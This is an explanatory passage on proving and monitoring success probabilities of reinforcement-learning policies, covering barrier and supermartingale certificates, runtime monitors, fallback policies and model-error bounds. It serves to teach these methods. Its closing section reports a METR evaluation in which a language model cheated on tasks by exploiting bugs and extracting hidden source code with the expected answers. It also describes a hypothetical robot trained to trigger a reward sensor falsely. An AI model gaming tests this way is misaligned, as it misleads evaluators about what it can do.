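Then the probability that the robot ever enters the unsafe set is at most the value of F at its starting state. Such a function is called a *barrier function*. Its values along a run form a *supermartingale*, a random process whose expected next value is never higher than its current value.

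The proof uses *Ville's inequality*, which extends Markov's inequality to a whole run. If a non-negative supermartingale starts at m, the probability that it ever reaches c is at most m/c. If we stop each run when it first reaches c, the average value over all runs never rises above m. Each stopped run has a value of at least c, so at most a fraction m/c of the runs can have stopped, however long we wait. For the barrier function, m is the value of F at the start and c is 1.

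Xue (2024) proves in *Sufficient and Necessary Barrier-like Conditions for Safety and Reach-avoid Verification* that the condition is also necessary. If the failure probability is at most 1%, some function with a starting value of at most 0.01 meets all three requirements. The failure probability itself, as a function of the state, is one such function. The theorem requires no assumption about endless episodes, because a robot that drives forever without hitting anyone is safe.

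Small violations add up here too. In *Finite-time Safety and Reach-avoid Verification of Stochastic Discrete-time Systems* (2024), Xue shows that if the average of F can rise by up to β at each step, the bound on the probability of failure within N steps rises by β × N. A violation of 0.001 at each step adds 0.1 to the bound over 100 steps, the same amount as with discounting at γ = 0.99.

### Ruling out endless loops

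Proving that the policy reaches the goal requires an extra condition. If we set γ to 1 in the one-sided Bellman inequality, the false solution for the storeroom, in which the robot drives back and forth forever, passes every check. The proof fails because the contribution of unfinished episodes no longer shrinks.

One remedy is to show separately that every episode ends. Xue assumes that, with probability 1, the system eventually either enters the goal set or leaves the safe set. The undiscounted inequality is then necessary and sufficient. The assumption holds, for example, if the safe set is bounded and Gaussian noise moves the system at every step, because the noise will eventually be large enough to push the system out of the safe set if it has not already reached the goal.

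The discounted inequality still works when endless loops are possible, provided γ is close enough to 1 for the required threshold. A discounted certificate can prove p exactly only when p is zero or the robot starts at the goal.

Another remedy is to require steady progress. *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2023) uses *reach-avoid supermartingales*, which an earlier paper introduced. Such a function G is never negative, is at most 1 at every starting state, and is at least λ > 1 in the unsafe set. At every state outside the goal set where G is at most λ, G must decrease on average by at least a constant ε > 0 in the next step.

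The storeroom cannot satisfy this condition, because each of its two squares would need a lower value than the other. More generally, a function that cannot go below 0 cannot keep falling by ε on average. Since G starts at 1 or less, it takes at most 1/ε steps on average for the robot to reach the goal or for G to reach λ. By Ville's inequality, G reaches λ with probability at most 1/λ, so

p ≥ 1 − 1/λ

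### A tighter reach-avoid bound

Žikelić and colleagues improve this bound without changing which functions qualify. They prove that every reach-avoid supermartingale has an average next value of at most α times its present value, for some α below 1. They also assume that the system can move only a limited distance in one step. This limits how much G can rise per step, so the system needs at least some number of steps N to get from a starting state to the unsafe set.

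Dividing G by α^t at step t gives another supermartingale. If the robot enters the unsafe set at step N or later, this new process has reached at least λ/α^N. By Ville's inequality,

p ≥ 1 − α^N/λ

They calculated both bounds for Stochastic Nine Rooms, a simulated navigation task with random disturbances:

| λ | Earlier bound | Tighter bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 91.820% |
| 100 | 99% | 99.866% |
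| 1,000 | 99.9% | 99.999% |

The improvement is small at λ = 10, but at λ = 100 the bound on the failure probability falls from 1% to 0.134%. The earlier formula gives the same guarantee only when λ reaches about 746. Žikelić and colleagues needed the improvement because they split a long task into stages with a separate policy for each, and the guarantee for the whole task is the product of the stages' guaranteed success probabilities. With five stages, raising each stage's guarantee from 99% to 99.866% raises the guarantee for the whole task from 95.1% to 99.3%.

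### Checking a neural network over a continuous space

A real robot has infinitely many possible states, so we can't check them one at a time as we did with the three squares. If the policy and the certificate are both neural networks, there is also generally no exact formula for the average next value. *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* (2022) describes a procedure that covers every state with finitely many calculations.

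The verifier lays a grid over the state space. At each grid point, it divides the range of the random disturbance into intervals and calculates an upper limit on the certificate's next value for each interval. It then averages these limits, weighted by the intervals' probabilities, to get an upper limit on the certificate's average next value.

The states between grid points require a margin. A function has *Lipschitz constant* L if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input. Let L_G, L_π and L_f be the constants of the certificate, the policy and the system's dynamics. At a distance r from a grid point, the action can differ by L_π × r and the next state by L_f × (1 + L_π) × r. The expected decrease can therefore differ by at most

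L_G × (1 + L_f × (1 + L_π)) × r

If the decrease at the grid point exceeds this margin by at least ε, every state within distance r passes the check.

Suppose L_G is 10 and the other two constants are 1. The margin is then 30 × r, so a certificate that decreases by 0.03 per step needs r below 0.001. That takes about a million grid points for a unit square and more than a trillion for a four-dimensional unit cube. If the check fails, the verifier can use a finer grid, or the training procedure can adjust the networks at the states that failed.

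Higher success probabilities make the check harder. A guarantee of 99.9999% from the simple formula requires λ to be a million, so G must rise from 1 to a million between the starting states and the unsafe set. If they are a metre apart, its Lipschitz constant is at least 999,999 per metre. Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, train a network to represent the logarithm of such a function, which has to rise only from 0 to 13.8. They also developed a fast way to calculate tighter limits on the Lipschitz constants, and report consistently verifying success probabilities as high as 99.9999%.

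These methods require knowledge of the system's dynamics, the Lipschitz constant of those dynamics, and the distribution of the disturbances. Žikelić and colleagues also assume a closed and bounded state space. Xue objects that this framework requires a bounded region that the system never leaves under any disturbance, and that many systems have no such region. Another method trains a barrier function without a model, but Žikelić and colleagues point out that it does not verify the function, so it provides no guarantee.

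*Time-Varying Reach-Avoid Control Certificates for Stochastic Systems* (2026) states that earlier certificates give conservative bounds and are practical to construct only for systems with few dimensions. Its method constructs the certificate and the controller without neural network verification.

### Certificates from reinforcement learning

Most methods find a certificate by solving an optimisation problem with the inequalities as constraints. *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026) proves that an ordinary value function can supply a certificate if the policy succeeds with probability 1.

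In the simplest case, the robot receives 1 point for every step it spends in the goal set and nothing elsewhere. Its value V is at most 1/(1 − γ), so the function

W(s) = 1/(1 − γ) − V(s)

is never negative. Outside the goal set, W falls on average at every step because the reward is one step closer. If the expected time to the goal is at most H steps from every state, the fall is at least (1 − γ) × γ^(H−1), so W meets the requirement of steady progress. For a robot that docks in exactly 20 steps and then stays there, W is 18.2 at γ = 0.99, and after one step it is 17.4.

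The theorems cover much more general tasks, such as visiting two places again and again while avoiding a third. For these, one version of the method rewards the robot in certain states and penalises it in others. The reward must be at least

(1/γ^(H+1) − 1)/(1 − γ)

times the penalty, where H now limits the expected number of penalised steps before the next reward. At γ = 0.99, the required ratio is 8.4 for H = 7 and 176 for H = 100. As with the goal ratio, the designer needs to know something about the policy's behaviour to choose a large enough reward.

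Abate and colleagues tested the method on a 20-by-20 grid where the agent moves as intended with probability 2/3 and otherwise slips to one side. For each of eight tasks, they compared a policy that always succeeds with one that sometimes fails. The value functions of all eight reliable policies passed the check, and those of the other eight failed. PRISM, a separate model checker, calculated success probabilities of 100% for the reliable policies and between 2% and 83% for the others.

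The researchers calculated these value functions exactly from known transition probabilities and left neural networks and continuous spaces to future work. The experiment therefore confirms the theorem on problems that a model checker can already solve. A trained approximation of W, like the max-min certificate of Pan and colleagues, would prove nothing until someone verified its inequality at every state. The certificates also cannot show that a policy succeeds with probability 0.95.

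At each step, Yun and colleagues' system simulates the backup policy from the robot's current state and allows only actions after which the robot can still return safely to the proven region. They therefore don't have to verify a function over the whole space or prove anything about the trained network. Their robots were safe in 100% of tests, including flights of a simulated quadrotor with a 10-dimensional state, and performed better than every other method they tested. However, the simulation requires known, deterministic dynamics, so the guarantee doesn't cover random disturbances.

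### Monitoring risk during a run

The true failure probability changes as the robot moves. In each state, it equals the average of the failure probabilities in the possible next states, so along a run it is a *martingale*, a process that on average neither rises nor falls. Ville's inequality applies to it as well. If the failure probability starts at 0.01, the probability that it ever reaches 0.5 is at most 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, so an alarm set at 0.5 would go off in at most 2% of runs.

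If the failure probability changes in small steps and every run ends in success or failure, it reaches 0.5 in about 2% of runs, and half of those runs still succeed. Switching to a safer policy at that point could prevent many of the failures. But if a worker steps out from behind a shelf, the failure probability may jump from 0.01 to 1, and the alarm comes too late to prevent the failure.

A critic's estimates can violate this limit. If estimates that start at 0.01 rise above 0.5 in 5% of a large number of runs, they cannot be the true failure probabilities.

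Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates*, test whether a certificate still holds on the deployed system. Their monitor places imaginary bets against the certificate. It starts with a wealth of 1 and at each step multiplies its wealth by 1 plus its stake times that step's score. They construct the scores to average at most zero while the certificate's inequality holds, which makes the wealth a supermartingale. By Ville's inequality, the wealth then has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so a monitor that raises an alarm at 20 has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false one.

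In one of their examples, if we take their unit of distance to be a metre, a robot moves 1 cm towards its target with probability 3/4 at each step and otherwise slips back 1 cm. The certificate is the distance to the target, which falls by half a centimetre per step on average. A slip scores 3/4 and a step forward scores −1/4. With a stake of 1, each slip multiplies the monitor's wealth by 1.75 and each step forward multiplies it by 0.75. If the robot comes to a slope where it slips half the time, the wealth typically grows by about 15% per step and passes 20 after about 22 steps.

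The robot may still reach the target after an alarm. If the robot never slips more than half the time, it still does so with probability 1, although the certificate no longer proves it. The absence of an alarm doesn't prove safety either, because the monitor observes only the states the robot visits. In experiments, Giacobbe and colleagues found that the monitor detected violations effectively after they changed the system's dynamics. Giving more weight to recent observations and nearby states improved the detection of local violations.

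### Switching to a fallback policy

A critic can also help provide a guarantee without supplying a probability. In *An agent design with goal reaching guarantees for enhancement of learning*, Osinenko, Yaremenko and colleagues (2024) state that learned critics and policies alone cannot guarantee in practice that a system reaches its goal. They therefore add a *fallback policy*, such as a conventional controller, that is already known to reach the goal.

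A robot that switches freely between two reliable policies can fail to reach its goal. If one policy drives clockwise round a block of shelves to the dock and the other drives anticlockwise, a robot that alternates between them at every step never arrives. Osinenko and colleagues prevent this by using the critic to limit switching during training. *A universal policy wrapper with guarantees* (Bolychev, Malaniya and colleagues, 2025) applies a simpler version of this method to a trained policy.

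The program stores the highest critic output so far. If the output in the current state exceeds that value by at least a fixed amount ν, the trained policy chooses the next action. Otherwise the fallback policy usually chooses it, but the trained policy still does so with a probability that shrinks over time.

By the theorem, if the fallback policy reaches the goal with probability at least 1 − ε from every state, so does the combination. The theorem assumes that the critic's output has an upper limit and that the probabilities of the extra trained-policy actions have a finite sum. If the critic's output starts at 40 and never exceeds 100, it can improve at most 6,000 times when ν is 0.01. The number of extra actions is also finite with probability 1, so eventually only the fallback policy acts.

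The proof requires the critic's outputs to have an upper limit, but they need not be meaningful. A bad critic can therefore waste time without affecting the guarantee. The shield of Fontanari and colleagues, by contrast, relied on the critic's estimate of a probability.

The theorem assumes that the fallback policy succeeds with probability at least 1 − ε from every state, which implies that it succeeds with probability 1. Its success probability along a run is a martingale that converges to 1 if the run succeeds and to 0 if it fails, and it cannot converge to 0 if it is always at least 1 − ε. The theorem therefore does not apply to any system that can fail irrecoverably. For example, a warehouse robot that has hit someone has a success probability of 0 whatever it does next, and nothing in the method stops the trained policy from causing the collision.

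A second theorem bounds how far the system strays from the goal and how long it takes to reach it, again with probability at least 1 − ε. The proof includes the fallback policy's risk only once, although the program may switch to that policy many times. With k switches, the total risk could be as high as k × ε.

Bolychev and colleagues tested the method on two simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and balancing a pole on a moving cart. They ran 30 trials for each setting, using trained policies from early, middle and late in training. With no extra actions from the trained policy, every trial reached the goal, and the combination of trained and fallback policies earned more reward than the fallback policy alone. Thirty successes out of 30 give a lower bound of 90.5% on the success probability at 95% confidence.

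Two other settings let the trained policy act more often, with initial probabilities of 0.5 and 0.95. These settings earned more reward with well-trained policies, but some trials with less-trained policies missed the goal. The researchers attribute this to episodes that were shorter than the time the theorem requires. At the 0.95 setting, the probability of an extra trained-policy action is still 86% after 1,000 steps, the longest episode they tested. The guarantee takes effect only much later, so within an episode the robot's success depended mostly on the trained policy.

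## Wrong models, changed conditions and mislabelled outcomes

An exact value or a verified certificate applies to only one set of transition probabilities. If those probabilities come from a simulator, the bound on success holds for the simulated robot. The real robot may do worse if, for example, the warehouse floor is more slippery than the simulated one. A model is *misspecified* if its transitions or rewards differ from the real ones, and an engineer who relies on such a model has to lower the bound to account for the difference.

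### How errors add up over an episode

The *total variation distance* between two predictions of the next state is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of states. Suppose this distance between the model and reality is at most ε in every state. The two distributions then overlap by at least 1 − ε, so we can draw the simulated and real next states jointly, making them identical with probability at least 1 − ε. As long as they are identical, we can repeat this from the shared state, so after H steps the two runs are still identical with probability at least (1 − ε)^H.

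Success within H steps can differ between the two runs only if they have separated. Hence

|p in reality − p in the model| ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)^H

where p is the probability of success within H steps. We can call the right-hand side the *transfer loss*. Bian and Abate (2017), in *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence*, prove this bound for any event that H steps are enough to decide. They also show that it is tight. If the simulated robot always docks at step 50, while the real one has a 1% chance of hitting someone at each step, the success probabilities are 1 and 0.605, and the bound allows a difference of exactly 0.395.

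| Largest error per step, ε | Loss over 10 steps | Over 50 steps | Over 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.6 points | 39.5 points | 99.3 points |
| 0.001 | 1.0 | 4.9 | 39.4 |
| 0.0001 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 4.9 |

A simulated success probability of 95% therefore guarantees a real success probability of only 55.5% if the model may be wrong by 1% at each of 50 steps. Keeping the loss below one percentage point would require a per-step error ε of about 0.0002.

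Bian and Abate give another interpretation of the distance between a model and reality. Suppose a fair coin decides whether an observer sees a simulated or a real episode, and the observer guesses which it was. If d is the largest difference between the model and reality in the probability of any event, the best possible observer guesses correctly with probability 1/2 + d/2. For d = 0.395, that is about 70% of the time. If a program can tell simulated from real episodes 80% of the time, the probability of some event differs by at least 60 percentage points, although that event need not be docking. A program's failure to tell them apart is only weak evidence that d is small, because a better program might succeed.

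The bound is often far too pessimistic for long deadlines. *Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulation for Continuous-Time Markov Chains* (2025) points out that bounds of this type approach 1 as time passes, though the real difference is usually much smaller. They ignore the runs that have already reached the goal, where no further error can affect the result. If we count errors only while an episode is running, the loss is at most

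ε × (expected number of steps in an episode)

In the three-square example, an episode from the aisle lasts 3.47 steps on average, so an ε of 0.01 lowers the success probability by at most 3.5 percentage points, even with no deadline. If the real robot has an extra 1% chance of a collision at every step, its success probability falls by 2.9 points, from 72% to 69.1%.

Without a deadline or a limit on the expected number of steps, even a tiny error in the model can greatly change the probability of success. *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations* (2024) shows that nearly identical states can differ in whether the goal is reachable from them at all. The two doors described earlier, one that opened once in a billion steps and one that never opened, are an example.

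### The simulation lemma and the size of the reward

The standard result on model error in reinforcement learning is the *simulation lemma*, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002. It limits the difference between a policy's values in two environments. When every step pays between 0 and 1 point and the model's rewards are correct, the limit is

γε/(1 − γ)²

At γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, this is 99 points, although no value can exceed 100. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, trace the looseness to the usual proof, which adds a new error at every step even after the two runs have completely separated. Using the overlap argument instead, they obtain

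1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε))

which is 49.7 points in the same example. They prove that no smaller limit is possible. In the worst case, a model error acts like extra discounting. One robot earns a point at every step forever, and the other does the same but has a chance ε of losing all future reward at each step, so its discount factor is in effect γ(1 − ε).

The same argument applies to a robot with a goal reward R. If incidental rewards are never negative and R is at least the incidental ceiling S, the remaining return always lies between 0 and R, and the value error is at most

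R × γε/(1 − γ(1 − ε))

The limit grows in proportion to R. When the engineer converts the value into a probability by dividing by R − S, the larger reward cancels out. Here are the results for γ = 0.99, ε = 0.001 and S = 50:

| Goal reward R | Largest error in the value | Resulting fall in the bound on p |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.0 points | 18.0 percentage points |
| 1,000 | 90.1 | 9.5 |
| 10,000 | 901 | 9.1 |

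Raising R removes the part of the loss caused by incidental reward, but at least 9.0 percentage points remain. Only a better model or a shorter episode can reduce the loss further.

### Why planning in a model exploits its errors

So far the policy has been fixed. Using the model to choose the policy makes the model's estimate of success less reliable, because the choice favours policies for which that estimate is too high.

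Suppose the warehouse has ten side doors. Each time the robot goes through one, it reaches the dock with probability 0.5 and otherwise gets locked in a storeroom. An engineer sends the robot through each door once and builds a deterministic model that predicts the same result every time. The model is right on average, since it predicts success for about five of the ten doors. But a planner will pick a door that worked in its trial if there is one, and the probability of that is 99.9%. The planner then reports a success probability of 1, although the true probability is 0.5. The theorems of An and colleagues do not apply here, because they assume an exact model.

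The deterministic model has a total variation error of 0.5 at each door, so the transfer loss correctly allows for the difference. More data reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. With 100 trials per door and a model that records the frequencies, the highest of the ten frequencies is about 0.58 on average. A critic's largest estimate is too high for the same reason.

Errors in rarely visited places are more dangerous, because ordinary tests may miss them. Suppose a simulator is exact on 999 squares out of 1,000, but on the last one it lets the robot drive straight through a shelf. Averaged over the squares, the error is at most 0.001. A policy that stays in the aisles succeeds equally often in the simulator and the warehouse, but one that takes the shortcut always succeeds in the simulator and never in the warehouse. Training will find the shortcut. The transfer bound remains correct,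 but ε has to be the largest error on any square the policy can reach, which here is 1.

*Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (2026) separates two sources of error in a simulated value. The simulator may predict the wrong reward for a given state and action, and its earlier mistakes may have put the simulated system into the wrong states. Because of the second source, a simulator can pass a check on recorded states and still produce a wrong value.

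The paper also bounds how much worse the policy that scores highest in the simulator can be than the best one available, and Lobel and Parr give the same argument. If the simulator's value for every policy is wrong by at most e, the loss is at most 2e. For example, if two policies have real success probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7 and the simulator is wrong by up to 0.1, both may score 0.8. The planner may then choose the worse one, which lowers the real success probability by 0.2. The success probability reported for the chosen policy is still wrong by at most 0.1, provided that the limit e holds for every policy the planner could have chosen.

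### Planning for the worst plausible model

An engineer can keep every model that is consistent with the data and calculate the lowest success probability among them. An *interval model* represents such a set of models by giving each transition probability a range. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2026) describes the usual construction. The engineer counts how often each action led to each next state and calculates a confidence interval for each transition probability. To be 95% confident that all the intervals are correct at once, the engineer divides the permitted 5% chance of error among them.

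A modified Bellman equation then gives the *robust value*. In each state, it averages over next states using whichever probabilities within the intervals make the average smallest. With at least 95% confidence, the real success probability is no lower than this value.

Because all the intervals hold at once, the guarantee also covers a policy that the planner chose because its estimated success rate was high. In the ten-door example, suppose the ten lower bounds must hold together with 95% confidence. After one trial per door, the Clopper–Pearson lower bound for a door that worked is 0.005, so the robust planner can guarantee almost no chance of success. After 100 trials per door, a door that worked 58 times has a lower bound of about 0.45, which is below the true 0.5.

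This makes the bound more conservative. Suppose the engineer observes 1,000 moves from each of the three squares on the way to the dock, and the frequencies match the true probabilities exactly. Each square has five possible next states, so the engineer needs 15 intervals. By Hoeffding's inequality, each interval extends 5.7 percentage points either side of the frequency. In the worst model, the approach leads to the dock with probability 0.843 instead of 0.9, the crossing leads to the approach with probability 0.543 instead of 0.6, and even the aisle leads to a collision 5.7% of the time. The robust success probability from the aisle is 56.6%, compared with a true probability of 72%. With 100,000 moves from each square, it rises to 70.3%.

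Direct testing would give a better bound for this one policy. Three thousand moves make up about 865 episodes, and counting the successes among them gives a 95% lower bound of about 69%. The interval model is worth using when the engineer wants to evaluate untried policies, or wants a bound for every starting square from the same data.

Much of the conservatism comes from treating every transition separately. In the worst model, one worker may be careless at one crossing and another at the next, even if the engineer knows that all the crossings are alike. Schnitzer and colleagues use such knowledge. In their example, a Mars rover communicates over two unreliable channels. Its chance of getting a message depends on its position and on the two channels' unknown reliabilities, which are the same everywhere, so observations from one place also narrow the possibilities elsewhere. On established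 benchmarks, they report substantially tighter estimates than the standard interval method gives.

In the simplest case, several transitions have exactly the same probability, so the engineer can pool their observations. Pooling data from 50 identical crossings makes each interval about seven times narrower. More complicated relations are harder to use because finding the best policy against a set of linked probabilities is NP-hard in general, meaning that no known algorithm does it efficiently for large problems. Schnitzer and colleagues therefore replace the exact set with larger, simpler ones, which keeps the guarantee valid but loosens it. *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* (2025) presents another method that needs less data. It learns how separate parts of the state, such as position and battery charge, behave and then combines the results. Its lower bound is valid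 after any number of observations.

The survey *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) notes that methods for tasks without a time limit give "anytime or best-effort guarantees". An engineer can trust such a bound at any moment, but cannot know in advance how many observations it will need to be useful.

### Bounds from both sides

A low robust value may mean that the policy is bad or that there is too little data. An upper bound on the success probability helps distinguish these cases.

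Palasamudram and colleagues calculate both bounds from the same counts. They reduce each observed frequency by the width of its confidence interval, which leaves some probability unassigned in every state. They count this remainder as failure for the lower bound and as success for the upper bound. With 1,000 moves from each of the three squares, the bounds from the aisle are 53% and 86%. The lower bound is slightly weaker than the robust value of 56.6% because the interval model also limits how frequent a collision can be.

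If the warehouse requires a 90% success rate, the engineer can reject this policy at once. If it requires 70%, more data might show whether the policy meets that requirement.

Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues (2024) developed methods of this kind in *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* to find the highest success probability any policy can achieve. They note that until about a decade ago, even popular verification programs calculated only a lower bound and had no reliable rule for stopping, so they could stop while still far from the answer. With an upper bound as well, a program can run until the two bounds are close enough.

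Endless loops are again the main obstacle. In the storeroom, the upper bound starts at 1 and stays there, just as the false solution did. When the transition probabilities are unknown, the algorithm of Brázdil and colleagues identifies regions that the robot has not left for a long time and treats them as probable loops. The lower bound starts at 0 and does not have this problem, so someone who needs only a guarantee of success does not need to detect loops.

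### When the conditions change

Confidence intervals apply only to the place and time in which the engineer collected the data. Data from a million moves on a dry floor narrow the intervals for a dry floor, but they don't show how much the probabilities change when the floor is wet.

The shielded Hopper robot's success rate fell when the disturbances grew beyond those used in training. No amount of additional training data at the old disturbance level would have revealed the size of this fall.

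An explicit allowance can cover the difference between practice and real conditions. *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter, 2021) uses the example of a tightrope walker who practises on a rope a few feet above the ground before crossing between two towers. The algorithm receives a rule that matches each position on the practice rope to one on the high rope, and a limit on how much the next-state probabilities can differ between them. It can then use safe practice to decide whether a dangerous action is acceptable.

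They measure the difference by summing the absolute differences between the probabilities, which gives twice the total variation distance. Total variation distance obeys the triangle inequality, so if the estimated probabilities are within 0.005 of the practice hall's, and the warehouse's are also within 0.005 of the practice hall's, ε is at most 0.01.

Suppose that the 70.3% bound for the aisle came from a practice hall, and that the warehouse's next-state probabilities differ from the hall's by at most 0.02 in total variation. Episodes in the hall last 3.47 steps on average, so this difference can lower the probability of success by up to 6.9 percentage points, and the guarantee for the warehouse is 63.4%.

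The figure of 0.02 has to come from outside the practice data. An engineer might derive it from the physics of the wheels or measure it through real trials in the warehouse. Roderick and colleagues assume that the algorithm is given the limit and an initial set of actions known to be safe. They argue that without some prior knowledge of this kind, nobody could guarantee that even the first step is safe. If the allowance is too small, the stated confidence level is meaningless, however much data was used to compute the intervals.

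### When the rewarded event is not the intended outcome

Even with a perfect model, the reward may be given for the wrong event. Suppose a pressure sensor at the dock triggers the goal reward. A box falling on the sensor would also trigger the reward, so every bound on the success probability would actually bound the probability that the sensor fires.

An episode in which the sensor fires either has the intended outcome or has a *false reward*. Therefore

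P(intended outcome) ≥ P(rewarded event) − P(false reward)

If the sensor fires in at least 95% of all episodes and fires falsely in at most 3% of all episodes, the robot docks as intended in at least 92%. Successes that the sensor misses only make the bound more conservative. If the 3% were instead a limit on the share of rewarded episodes that are false, the bound would be 0.95 × 0.97, or 92.15%.

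A larger goal reward does not help, because it makes a false reward equally attractive. If the sensor gives 10,000 points instead of 100, the value may be enough to prove that the sensor almost always fires, but the rate of false rewards remains unknown.

That rate also depends on the policy. An engineer might test the sensor with an early policy and find one false signal in 1,000 episodes. With further training, the policy may learn to push a box onto the sensor because this is quicker than docking. The sensor then gives a false signal in every episode, and subtracting the old rate from the apparent success rate would give a "guarantee" of 99.9% for a robot that never docks. This resembles the planner that found a route through the shelf, because training favours any behaviour that the reward counts as success, even when it does so by mistake.

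The engineer therefore has to check episodes of the finished policy. If inspectors examine 299 randomly chosen rewarded episodes and find that all of them are genuine, they can be 95% confident that at most 1% of rewarded episodes are false. If that bound holds and the rewarded event has a probability of at least 95%, the intended outcome has a probability of at least 94%. This works only if the inspectors can recognise a false reward.

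An evaluation of a language model shows how much can depend on this label. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, gave OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol a set of software tasks to estimate its *50% time horizon*, which is the length of task, in working time for a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. In some runs the model cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that contained details of the expected answer. The estimate depended heavily on how METR counted these attempts:

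| Cheating attempts counted as | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The first and last estimates differ by a factor of more than 20, although they come from the same runs. METR does not regard any of the three as a robust measurement. Excluding the cheating attempts was not neutral, because it left no data for several informative long tasks. This is why the interval in the middle row is so wide.

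Counting the cheating attempts as failures matches the inequality above most closely, because it subtracts the false rewards. It measures how often the model solved the tasks as intended, but may understate how often it could have, because a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly. Any cheating that METR did not detect would inflate the figure. METR also believes the amount of cheating depends partly on the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks, so a rate of false rewards measured with one set of instructions may not hold for another.
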